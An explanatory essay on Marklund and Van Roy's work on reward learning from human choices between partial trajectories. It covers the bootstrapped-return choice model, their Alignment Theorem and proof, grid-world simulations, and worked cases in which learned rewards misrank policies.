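# Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy on separating goals from beliefs in human choices

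## What a choice between two clips of behaviour reveals

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, is a preprint about reward learning, the branch of machine learning in which a computer system infers what a person wants from their choices. Usually the person watches two short clips of the behaviour of an agent (anything that acts towards a goal, such as a robot or a game-playing program) and picks one. The person repeats this with hundreds or thousands of pairs, and the system looks for goals that would explain the choices.

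A choice between two clips depends on beliefs as well as goals. Suppose a chess player who cares only about winning sees one clip in which her side captures the opponent's queen and another in which it shuffles a rook back and forth. She will probably choose the first, because she expects the game to go better from there. A system that assumes her choice reflects only her goals will conclude that she likes capturing queens. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn that a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them even if doing so loses the game. They were thinking of a programmer who writes the reward by hand, but a machine that infers the reward from choices can end up rewarding queen captures without anyone having decided that it should.

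The player's expectation may also be wrong, perhaps because the queen was bait. Her choice then reflects both her goal and a mistake about chess, and a machine meant to play better than she does should learn only the goal. Marklund and Van Roy propose a model of choice that represents expectations separately from goals, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner using it can recover the goal even when the expectations are false.

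Marklund, a doctoral student in computer science advised by Van Roy, works on the alignment problem. Van Roy has been on the Stanford University faculty since 1998 and founded DeepMind's first research team in the United States. They posted the preprint on 30 October 2024 and revised it twice that December, the last time on the 21st. Their follow-up with Alex Infanger, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), examines how much damage a learner does when it confuses means with ends. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should find a healthier ice cream.

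### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. At each moment, the agent is in a state s (in chess, the position on the board) and takes an action a (a move). A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition probabilities, P, give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts. In chess, they account for the opponent's possible replies.

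A reward function, r, assigns each state and action a number that expresses how far it serves the person's goals in itself. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the obvious one for chess, which assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other position, even one where the player is a queen up.

A value function, V, gives the total future reward a person expects from each state. Being a queen up has a reward of 0 but, for most players, a value close to 1. To estimate that value, a player needs beliefs about P and π, that is, about how the opponent will reply and how well her own side will follow up. She doesn't need those beliefs to know that she wants to win. So r represents her goals, while V combines them with her beliefs about how things will turn out.

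### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train AI systems on people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set the pattern in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a simulated world or a video game and trains to collect as much estimated reward as it can. People compare pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward function to fit the comparisons so far. As the agent's behaviour changes, it provides new clips to compare. Contractors did most of the comparing and took three to five seconds on an average pair. The researchers themselves used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, though they had no ready-made reward function for the task.

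Fitting the network means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. To compute those probabilities, the learner must assume something about how people choose. Work in this area assumes a formula that gives each clip a score and a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Marklund and Van Roy keep the usual rule but change the scoring formula.

### Three scores

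Write a clip as a partial trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ) that ends in some state sₙ. The score that Christiano and colleagues popularised is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip:

partial return = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

The partial return is simple, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes it as the most common choice. But the formula has no term for anything that happens after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. One clip stops while the car is heading straight for a brick wall, and in the other the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward for its clip, while the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet,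 so the partial return favours the car that is about to hit the wall. In a game such as chess or soccer, where reward comes only at the end, nearly all clips tie.

Knox and colleagues proposed to score decisions instead. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible ever after. The advantage of an action is its shortfall against the best action available in that state:

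Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − the largest Q(s, b) over all actions b

The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action a negative one. Adding these up over the clip gives the second score:

cumulative advantage = Δ(s₀, a₀) + Δ(s₁, a₁) + … + Δ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Knox and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it regret. The car that swerves now wins, assuming that swerving was the best thing to do. But Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on people recognising optimal behaviour when they see it, and that people will be less able to do so where they have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy consider this a serious weakness, since one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people make badly.

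Their own score goes back to the partial return and adds one term, the value that the person assigns to the state where the clip stops:

bootstrapped return = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

The quantity already appears in textbooks as the N-step return. "Bootstrapped" means that an estimate, V, replaces rewards that haven't been observed yet. Knox and colleagues briefly tried a version in an appendix, with V fixed at the value of optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy instead let V be the person's own estimate, accurate or not.

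A lottery ticket shows how the three scores can differ. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 100, so buying one loses 1 on average. A clip shows someone buying a ticket and learning that it has won, but stops before the money arrives. Its partial return is −2, its cumulative advantage is −1, and its bootstrapped return is −2 + 100 = 98. Another clip, in which the person keeps the money, scores 0 on all three. Only the bootstrapped return favours the ticket, because it counts the value of the situation at the end of the clip, including the lucky win, while the advantage rates the decision by its expected result before the draw. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can choose in either way, and that their training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

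Knox and colleagues show that if every action has one certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel. The cumulative advantage then equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state (V here is the value of acting as well as possible). Two clips that start in the same state therefore differ by the same amount on both scores.

### From scores to choices

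People are not perfectly consistent, least of all when two clips strike them as about equally good. The logit choice model allows for this by making the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

probability of choosing clip A over clip B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88 and a gap of 5 more than 0.99. The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their order. If every reward were divided by ten, a choice that was 88 per cent likely would become 55 per cent likely. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random,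 because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

With the bootstrapped return as the score, the learner has two unknown functions to estimate, r and V. It fits both at once, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(sum, over all recorded choices, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose)

Afterwards the agent trains on r alone. V has done its work by absorbing the part of each choice that came from expectations.

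### A row of six cells

Marklund and Van Roy explain their idea with a robot on a small grid. A simpler version uses a single row of cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the robot at cell 1. Reaching the treasure at cell 5 earns 10 points and ends the task, and each step subtracts 1 point. In clip A the robot moves one step left to cell 0, and in clip B it moves two steps right to cell 3.

Two people compare the clips, and both want the robot to reach the treasure in as few steps as possible. Ruth knows that the row stops at cell 0, but Karl believes that it wraps around, so that a robot moving left from cell 0 reappears at cell 5. Neither clip shows the robot trying this, so Karl can't tell from them that he is wrong.

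By partial return, clip A scores −1 and clip B scores −2. Both people would therefore choose A with probability 0.73, only because it is shorter.

The bootstrapped return also includes the value Ruth and Karl each expect after the clip. From cell 0, Ruth expects to take five more steps to the treasure, which gives a value of 10 − 5 = 5. Karl expects to take one step, which gives a value of 9. From cell 3, both expect to take two steps, which gives a value of 8.

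| Person and clip | Partial return | Value of last cell | Bootstrapped return | Cumulative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, clip A (left) | −1 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Ruth, clip B (right) | −2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Karl, clip A (left) | −1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Karl, clip B (right) | −2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Ruth and Karl have the same goal, but Ruth chooses B with a probability of about 0.88, and Karl chooses A with the same probability.

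The last column follows from the values at the starting cell. For Ruth, cell 1 is four steps from the treasure and worth 6. Stepping left costs 1 and leads to a cell worth 5, for a total of 4, which is 2 less than the 6 she could have had. Both steps right are the best moves available, so they lose nothing. For Karl, cell 1 is only two steps from the treasure, going left, and is worth 8. Stepping left is his best move. The first step right costs 1 and leads to cell 2, which is worth 7 whichever way he goes from there, for a total of 6, which is 2 less than the 8 he could have had. The second step right loses nothing more.

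The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return predict the same choices here, so nobody could tell from this pair of clips which describes Ruth and Karl better. But a learner would draw different conclusions from the choices depending on which one it used. With the bootstrapped return, Karl's mistake can be represented in V, as a 9 at cell 0 where Ruth has a 5, while r stays the same for both. The cumulative advantage doesn't represent the mistake separately, so a learner that knows the row stops at cell 0, and assumes Karl knows it too, has to explain his preference for the left by supposing that he wants something there.

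A single choice of A cannot rule that explanation out under the bootstrapped return either, because someone who simply liked having the robot at cell 0 might also pick A. But a reward counts at every step, while the value of the last state counts only once, so clips of different lengths can distinguish reward from value. If waiting in place carries the usual reward of −1 per step, Karl scores a clip in which the robot waits at cell 0 for one step at −1 + 9 = 8 and a clip in which it waits there for three steps at −3 + 9 = 6, and prefers the shorter clip. A person who got a reward of 1 from each step the robot spent at cell 0 would prefer the longer clip by the same margin of 2, whatever value that person put on ending up there.

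## The theorem: when choices determine goals whatever the beliefs

Clips of a robot waiting at cell 0 can show that Karl isn't simply fond of that cell. Marklund and Van Roy prove a much more general result, the Alignment Theorem. It links a person's ranking of clips, which a learner can find out by asking, to their ranking of whole futures. The learner needs the ranking of futures but can't ask for it, because nobody could watch two endless futures and pick one.

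### Ranking futures and ranking clips

A future here is a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. Any policy produces a lottery when an agent follows it in the real world, so a person's ranking of lotteries determines which policies the person would want the agent to follow.

A lottery's probabilities are stated, so a person's ranking of lotteries reflects only their goals. For example, someone who wants to win at chess can prefer a 60 per cent chance of winning to a 40 per cent chance without knowing how the pieces move.

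A reward function r expresses this ranking if the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward. Since endless totals are often infinite, Marklund and Van Roy multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1, and compare the totals as γ approaches 1:

lottery L is at least as good as lottery M if and only if the limit, as γ → 1, of (expected Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) under L − expected Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) under M) is at least 0

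In effect, the preferred lottery is the one with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one that pays more along the way. A lottery that pays one point every thousand steps forever is therefore preferred to one that pays 1,000 points immediately and nothing afterwards.

A pair (r, V) expresses the person's ranking of clips if the person always prefers the clip with the higher bootstrapped return. The theorem assumes two axioms.

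**Axiom 1.** Some reward function expresses the person's ranking of lotteries.

**Axiom 2.** There are a policy π and transition probabilities P such that the person prefers clip h to clip h′ exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with h and continues under π and P to the one that starts with h′ and continues the same way.

In Axiom 2, π and P represent the person's beliefs about what would happen next. These beliefs may be wrong, and π need not be a good policy. But the axiom requires that, under π and P, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on where it starts.

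Anyone who would take the 1,000 points breaks Axiom 1. Marklund and Van Roy assume the axiom, though they could have derived it from more basic principles of rational choice, as economists do. They concentrate instead on the link between clips and futures.

Given both axioms, the theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair (r, V) expresses the person's ranking of clips.
2. If a pair (r, V) expresses the person's ranking of clips, then its r expresses the person's ranking of lotteries.

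Neither π nor P appears in the second part. A learner that finds any pair fitting the ranking of clips has an aligned reward function, without having to work out what the person believes.

### The proof

The proof begins by subtracting an average. In a version of the six-cell task that never ends, the robot spends one step at cell 5 collecting its 10 points and then returns to cell 1. It still loses 1 point for every step that begins in another cell. Ruth imagines the robot looping through five cells (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), which earns 10 − 4 = 6 points per loop, or 1.2 per step. Karl, who thinks the row wraps around, imagines a loop of three cells (1, 0, 5), which earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, or about 2.67 per step.

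The relative reward is the reward minus this imagined average:

| Person | Imagined average | Relative reward at cell 5 | Relative reward elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.20 | 8.80 | −2.20 | 11 |
| Karl | 2.67 | 7.33 | −3.67 | 11 |

The relative rewards add up to zero over each imagined loop, so their expected total from any cell onwards stays finite. Marklund and Van Roy call this total the cell's relative value. The imagined average is the same after every clip, so subtracting it doesn't change how any two clips rank.

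Next, split the total for a future that begins with a given clip into the part inside the clip and the part after it:

total relative reward = sum of the relative rewards in the clip + relative value of the clip's final state

The right-hand side is a bootstrapped return. By Axiom 2, the person ranks clips by the left-hand side, so relative reward and relative value form a pair that expresses the ranking, which proves the first part.

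The second part is harder to prove because a learner might find another pair that fits the ranking equally well. Marklund and Van Roy show that every such pair has essentially the same r. Their proof compares clips that end in the same state. The value of that state is the same for all of them and cancels, so rewards alone determine the ranking of clips of equal length. The ranking of one-step clips therefore identifies the state-action combinations with the highest and lowest rewards. The rewards are then rescaled so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0.

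Every other reward now lies between 0 and 1, and comparisons between long clips can measure it. Suppose the unknown reward is 0.3. A clip that repeats it ten times scores 3. This clip beats one with two steps at the best reward and eight at the worst, which scores 2, and loses to one with four at the best and six at the worst, which scores 4. The unknown reward must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.4. With clips of a hundred steps, the repeated reward beats a mix with 29 steps at the best reward and loses to a mix with 31, so the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.31. Longer clips can make it as narrow as desired. Marklund and Van Roy draw the mixed clip at random and use the law of large numbers, but fixed counts also work. Economists usually measure the strength of a preference by offering people gambles, and this method replaces the gamble's mix of chances with a mix of rewards over time.

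So any r that fits the ranking of clips equals the person's true reward function multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The second part follows because neither the multiplication nor the constant changes the order of lotteries. The constant doesn't change it because adding it to every step adds the same amount to every infinite trajectory.

It also explains how a learner can ignore false beliefs. Karl's mistake affects his relative rewards only through the imagined average, which is one number for the whole row. His relative rewards are about 1.47 lower than Ruth's in every cell, so collecting the treasure is worth 11 more than an ordinary step for both of them. The rest of Karl's mistake is reflected in V.

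The constant is harmless only because infinite trajectories all have the same number of steps. In a task that stops at the treasure, adding 2 points to every step would turn a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, and an agent would score higher by wandering than by finishing. A designer can avoid this by treating "finished" as another state, with its own reward, where the agent stays forever.

### Where the assumptions matter

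The restriction on π and P excludes some ordinary beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that a robot that falls downstairs will stay broken forever, while one that stays upstairs will keep doing useful work. The long-run average then depends on how the clip ends. Under Axiom 1, this person must prefer any clip that ends with a working robot to any clip that ends with a broken one, whatever else happens in them, and no finite V can guarantee that for clips of every length. A large V would probably be enough for clips of a few seconds, but the theorem covers only people who expect the effects of a clip to wear off.

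The theorem also assumes that the person attaches rewards to the same states that the learner observes. If a householder dislikes the robot entering a room it has already cleaned, her reward depends on where the robot has been, and a learner that records only the robot's present position cannot represent that reward. Marklund and Van Roy call this a strong assumption and expect that others can relax it. Van Roy points out in his lecture notes that the learner would then have to work out which states people have in mind as well as what rewards they attach to them.

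Under Axiom 2, the person's beliefs about how the world works stay the same from one comparison to the next, but in practice a clip might change them. If Karl watches the robot push against the left-hand wall and stay in cell 0, he may realise that the row doesn't wrap around, and from then on he'll value cell 0 at 5 instead of 9. A learner that fits one V to his choices from before and after that moment will miss this change. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which the person is uncertain about P and learns from each clip.

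A different difficulty arises when a person doesn't look beyond the end of the clip and ranks clips by partial return, which is the same as having a V of zero everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states and one action, where acting in state 1 gives a reward of 1 and acting in state 2 gives a reward of −1. A clip that goes from state 1 to state 2 scores 1 + 0 = 1, and a clip that consists only of state 1 scores 0, so the person prefers the longer clip. But the longer clip is the shorter one followed by the worst possible transition. Axiom 2 therefore fails, because no belief about the future could make the longer clip the better start.

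They fix this by adding a fictitious state and a fictitious action, both with zero reward. The person now "imagines" that after every clip the agent takes the fictitious action, moves to the fictitious state and stays there. Axiom 2 holds again, and a corollary of the theorem shows that r still ranks lotteries correctly among the real states and actions.

The same device works for any V. If the fictitious action earns V(s) when the agent takes it in state s, the imagined future after each clip is worth exactly V of the clip's last state. V therefore doesn't have to be a forecast, and could even reflect a superstition about corner cells. The theorem requires that the person add up the rewards within the clip correctly and let everything else depend only on the final state. Someone who gave the last second of each clip double weight would violate that condition, however accurate their beliefs.

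The proof uses all sequences of states and actions, including those the real environment can't produce, and Marklund and Van Roy don't discuss this limitation. For example, measuring the reward for stepping right from cell 4 requires a clip in which the robot steps right from cell 4 ten times in a row without arriving at cell 5.

Real clips alone can leave the learner unable to tell a false belief from a taste for moving left. Suppose that both clips in every pair start in the same cell, as they did in the comparisons with Ruth and Karl. A third person values the cells as Ruth does, but gains 1 point for each step left from cell 2 or cell 1 and loses 3 for each step right from cell 0 or cell 1. For this person, the clip with one step left from cell 1 scores 1 + 5 = 6, and the clip with two steps right scores −3 − 1 + 8 = 4. Karl's scores were 8 and 6, so the gap is 2 for both people. Their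 gaps also match in every other pair of this kind, including those with waiting clips, so more data of this kind would not help.

The confusion is harmless in this row because whatever the robot gains by going left, it loses on the way back. It could cause harm in a building where the robot could leave cell 0 by another door and go round again. Comparing clips that start in different cells removes the ambiguity, so the choice of clips matters as well as their number.

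### Learning from actions alone

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from what a person does, without asking for comparisons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside a similar tradition in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. A basic problem in both fields, they say, is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

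False beliefs make the problem worse. If Karl held the controls, someone who saw only his actions couldn't tell whether he was mistaken or liked cell 0. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found that standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations from a user with false beliefs about how actions work. It succeeded once they estimated those beliefs and included them in the model of the user. But to estimate beliefs, their method needs some tasks where the user's goal is already known.

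Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never determine a person's goals. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including reasoning, biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. So a person might want nothing and act by rote, or want to do each thing they do for its own sake, or want the exact opposite and always choose the worst action by their own goals. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these are among the simplest. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any explanation also gives another that is about as simple.

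In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her. She calls, paying to see his cards. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confident play has convinced her that he has them. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs.

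The Alignment Theorem avoids this result partly because clips include outcomes as well as actions, and Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person can tell to some extent whether an outcome is good. If Alice compared a clip in which she wins the pot with one in which she loses it, her choice wouldn't depend on a guess about Bob's cards.

Outcomes are not enough without an assumption about the planner. Someone who always picked the worse clip would make the same choices as someone with the opposite r and V who always picked the better one, so a learner couldn't tell them apart from any amount of data. Axiom 2 rules out the first person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any method for inferring goals needs "normative assumptions" like this, which can't be learned from observation. The Alignment Theorem is consistent with their result and shows how much a learner can recover after making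 one such assumption.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, respond similarly to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. They argue that it applies when how a person computes decisions is unknown, so they fix that computation and infer the reward function and the beliefs together. Their data are ratings of a robot's behaviour, and they assume that people rate a robot by how closely it follows what they think is the best policy. In a simulated grid of 49 cells, a rater believed that the "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned rewards pointing in the opposite direction from the true ones, while Gong and Zhang's method recovered the right pattern. They acknowledge that several combinations of reward and belief can still fit the same ratings, and that learning the beliefs as well makes this ambiguity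 worse.

Their learner also has to estimate 196 probability distributions, which describe what the rater believes each of four actions does in each of 49 cells. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return would need only 49 values, one for each cell, but it wouldn't identify the rater's mistaken beliefs and so couldn't correct them.

In both models the false beliefs concern how the world works. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead consider false beliefs about what the AI has just done, such as when evaluators think a robot hand has grasped a ball but the hand is only in front of it. They first assume that the learner knows how the person forms such beliefs, and ask what remains ambiguous about the person's goals. Nothing does if the situations the person judges are varied enough, in a sense they define precisely. They don't expect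 anyone to know a person's beliefs exactly, so they also show that a more flexible model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can.

The idea of recovering goals and beliefs from the same choices is much older than reward learning. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage set out axioms under which a person's choices reveal both their goals, represented by a utility function, and their beliefs, represented by subjective probabilities. Marklund and Van Roy recover less about beliefs, because V mixes the person's probabilities with their rewards, and many different beliefs about the world could produce the same V. They would like to follow Savage further by deriving their two axioms from simpler ones that mention neither reward nor probability.

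## Simulation and worked cases: recovering the reward, and failing to

The Alignment Theorem is about a learner that knows how a person ranks every possible clip. A real learner has a limited number of choices to learn from, and people don't always choose the clip they rank higher. Marklund and Van Roy therefore ran a simulation to see how many choices a learner needs.

### Two simulated people on a grid

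Their learner keeps a table of rewards and state values. For each recorded choice, it calculates how probable the choice was according to the table. It then raises the rewards in the chosen clip and the value of that clip's final state, and lowers the corresponding numbers for the rejected clip, making bigger changes when the choice was more surprising. This procedure, stochastic gradient descent, gradually reduces the loss, or negative log-likelihood. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can supply the rewards and values instead.

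The robot moves on a grid of five rows and five columns. Two simulated people want it to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the reward is 1 in that corner and 0 everywhere else. Both expect the robot to get a step closer to the corner 90 per cent of the time and to stay where it is the other 10 per cent. They disagree only about the walls. The first person knows the robot can't pass through them, while the second believes it would come out on the opposite side.

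This disagreement reverses some of their choices. Once the average reward is subtracted, as in the proof of the theorem, the value of a cell is minus the number of steps the person expects the robot to need to reach the goal. From the centre, both people expect about 4.4 steps. From the bottom left corner, the first person expects 8.9 steps and the second expects 2.2, by way of the walls. If one clip ends in the centre, another ends in the bottom left corner, and neither passes through the goal, the first person will choose the centre about 99 per cent of the time and the second will choose the corner about 90 per cent of the time.

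The clips had a length of 3 and showed the robot moving at random, starting from a randomly chosen cell. To make the task harder, Marklund and Van Roy left out comparisons between clips that ended in the same cell. They rescaled the learned rewards so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, and measured the root-mean-square error. The learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1, and it recovered the same reward function from both people.

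That is a lot of choices for 25 cells. They would take 12 to 21 hours at three to five seconds each, the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments. This figure is a poor guide to larger tasks, though, because a table has to learn about every cell separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones.

Large values make the rewards harder to learn. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's V by 2, 4 and 8, learning slowed significantly. The logit model explains why. If two clips end in equally valuable states, an extra point of reward raises the probability of choosing a clip from 50 to 73 per cent. If the clip's final state is worth 4.4 points less than the other's, the same extra point raises it only from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, so the learner needs many more choices to detect the difference.

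Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same cell, especially with the larger values, because V then cancels out of every comparison. In this case the partial return and the bootstrapped return predict the same choices, so even a standard learner would recover the reward. But outside a small grid, two clips seldom end in exactly the same state.

The simulated people chose by the logit model with the bootstrapped return, and the learner fitted the same model. The simulation therefore tests whether a learner can estimate r from noisy choices. It provides no evidence that real people choose this way.

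### When the learner assumes the wrong score

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when people choose by one score and the learner assumes another. They give the learner unlimited data. Where people choose by cumulative advantage, the learner also gets the true transition probabilities, and the only question is whether the learned reward ranks policies correctly in the real environment. "Yes" in the table means the learner is guaranteed to learn an aligned reward function.

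| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes people choose by bootstrapped return can handle people who choose by partial return, since it can set V to zero. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage can go wrong. For example, staying in a good state might give a reward of −0.01, moving from it to a bad state a reward of 0, and each step in the bad state a reward of −1. People who judge one-step clips by partial return prefer the move. The learner infers that moving is better in the long run, so its agent leaves the good state for the bad one.

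All three learners succeed if people choose by cumulative advantage and understand the environment. A policy's expected total advantage equals its expected total reward minus an amount that depends only on the starting state, so an agent can treat advantages as rewards without changing which policies are better.

If people choose by cumulative advantage and their beliefs are false, all three learners fail. Karl, who thinks the row of cells wraps around, would give a step left from cell 0 an advantage of 0, the highest possible, even in a clip that shows the robot bumping into the wall. A learner that assumes the partial return or the bootstrapped return would treat these advantages as rewards. Its agent could push against the wall forever, since no other move would score higher. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage looks for rewards that would make Karl's favourite moves the best ones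 in the real row, so its agent makes those moves.

V cannot account for Karl's mistake here because V applies only to the final state, while the mistake affects the score of every step. The advantage of the bootstrapped return therefore depends on people judging a clip by the situation it leads to. If they instead judge the clip's decisions by their own false beliefs, the new model handles those beliefs no better than the old ones.

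Marklund and Van Roy suggest covering some related ways of choosing by adding another unknown function to the learner's score, this one of the clip's first state. The learner could then represent people who judge how much a clip improved the situation, scoring it by the bootstrapped return minus the value of the first state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* calls this score the change in expected return, but its version assumes that people know the environment and calculate values for optimal behaviour.

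The remaining case is people who choose by the bootstrapped return. Suppose that one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. Most of the learner's clips of the first action end in a state worth 1, and most of its clips of the second end in a state worth −1. These clips score 0 + 1 = 1 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so people usually choose the first action. A learner that assumes people choose by partial return will wrongly infer that the first action earns more. This can happen even if people's values are accurate, and what the learner infers depends on which clips it is given. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage can fail too. If people's V is zero, their bootstrapped return equals the partial return, so the earlier example of the good and bad states applies to them.

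### When the standard learner does no harm

A learner that assumes the partial return can sometimes recover the reward from people who choose by the bootstrapped return. The following derivation, which is not Marklund and Van Roy's, gives one such case.

Suppose that every action has one certain outcome, so that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. Suppose also that both clips in every pair start in the same state. Now consider this reward function:

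r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Over a whole clip, the values of the states in the middle cancel, as they do for the cumulative advantage, which leaves:

partial return under r̂ = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The last term is the same for both clips, so a learner that assumes people choose by partial return can use r̂ to predict every choice as well as someone who knows the person's own r and V.

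An agent trained on r̂ also ranks policies correctly by average reward. Over N steps, the sum of r̂ equals the sum of the true rewards plus V(s_N) − V(s₀). That difference is bounded, so its contribution to the average goes to zero as N grows.

Adding a difference of this kind to a reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policy whatever function replaces V. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives the argument for average reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that programmers often use shaping to build in prior knowledge about how to solve a task.

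Karl's false belief does no harm here. Under r̂, pushing against the wall at cell 0 has a reward of −1 + 9 − 9 = −1, its true reward, so the agent does better by walking to the treasure.

Policies with equal average rewards can still swap ranks, because r̂ also rewards the agent for the value of the state where it ends up. If every clip lasts only one step, harmful reward functions can fit the choices as well as r̂ does, because adding a bonus to all the actions in one state doesn't change any of the comparisons. Comparing one-step clips with two-step clips removes this ambiguity.

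The derivation fails if the clips in a pair start in different states, because their starting values don't cancel. It also fails if an action can have several outcomes, since r̂ has only one number for the action and can't match the value of each outcome. If the agent later moves to an environment where the same actions lead elsewhere, the values in r̂ may no longer cancel, as in the earlier example of a building with a second door. A learner that can attach rewards only to states cannot represent r̂, because V(s′) − V(s) depends on the move.

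### Treating means as ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues examine rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose each clip shows a single move, both clips in a pair start in the same state, and people choose by the bootstrapped return. The scores then differ only by the values of the two final states. A standard learner that includes the final state's reward in the clip's total will attribute the whole difference to reward. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states to one another, it learns a reward function equal to V plus a constant. This happens even if people's beliefs are perfectly accurate.

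Such a learner has completely confused reward with value. To describe milder cases, Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no higher than 1. Here V is the value of acting optimally, with the average reward subtracted. The number β is the degree of conflation, and β = 1 means that r̂ ranks policies as if V were the reward.

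One might expect a small β to be harmless, or even useful, since it rewards the agent for reaching states that people consider promising. Marklund and colleagues disprove this with an example that has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise remains there.
- The intermediate state, which they call the instrumental goal, has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
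- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy is always to move on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the other two, so a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1. A cycle then earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays at the intermediate state earns 1 per step.

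| Policy | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving through all three states | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore stay at the intermediate state, which is the worst possible behavior under the true reward.

This learned reward has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and with these values of M and ε, any degree above about 0.06 has the same result. If M is 200 and ε is 1/1000, a degree of about 0.006 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent stays at the intermediate state once M is large enough and ε is small enough. If the learner has mistaken V entirely for the reward and ε is 1/100, the agent stays there once M is slightly above 1.

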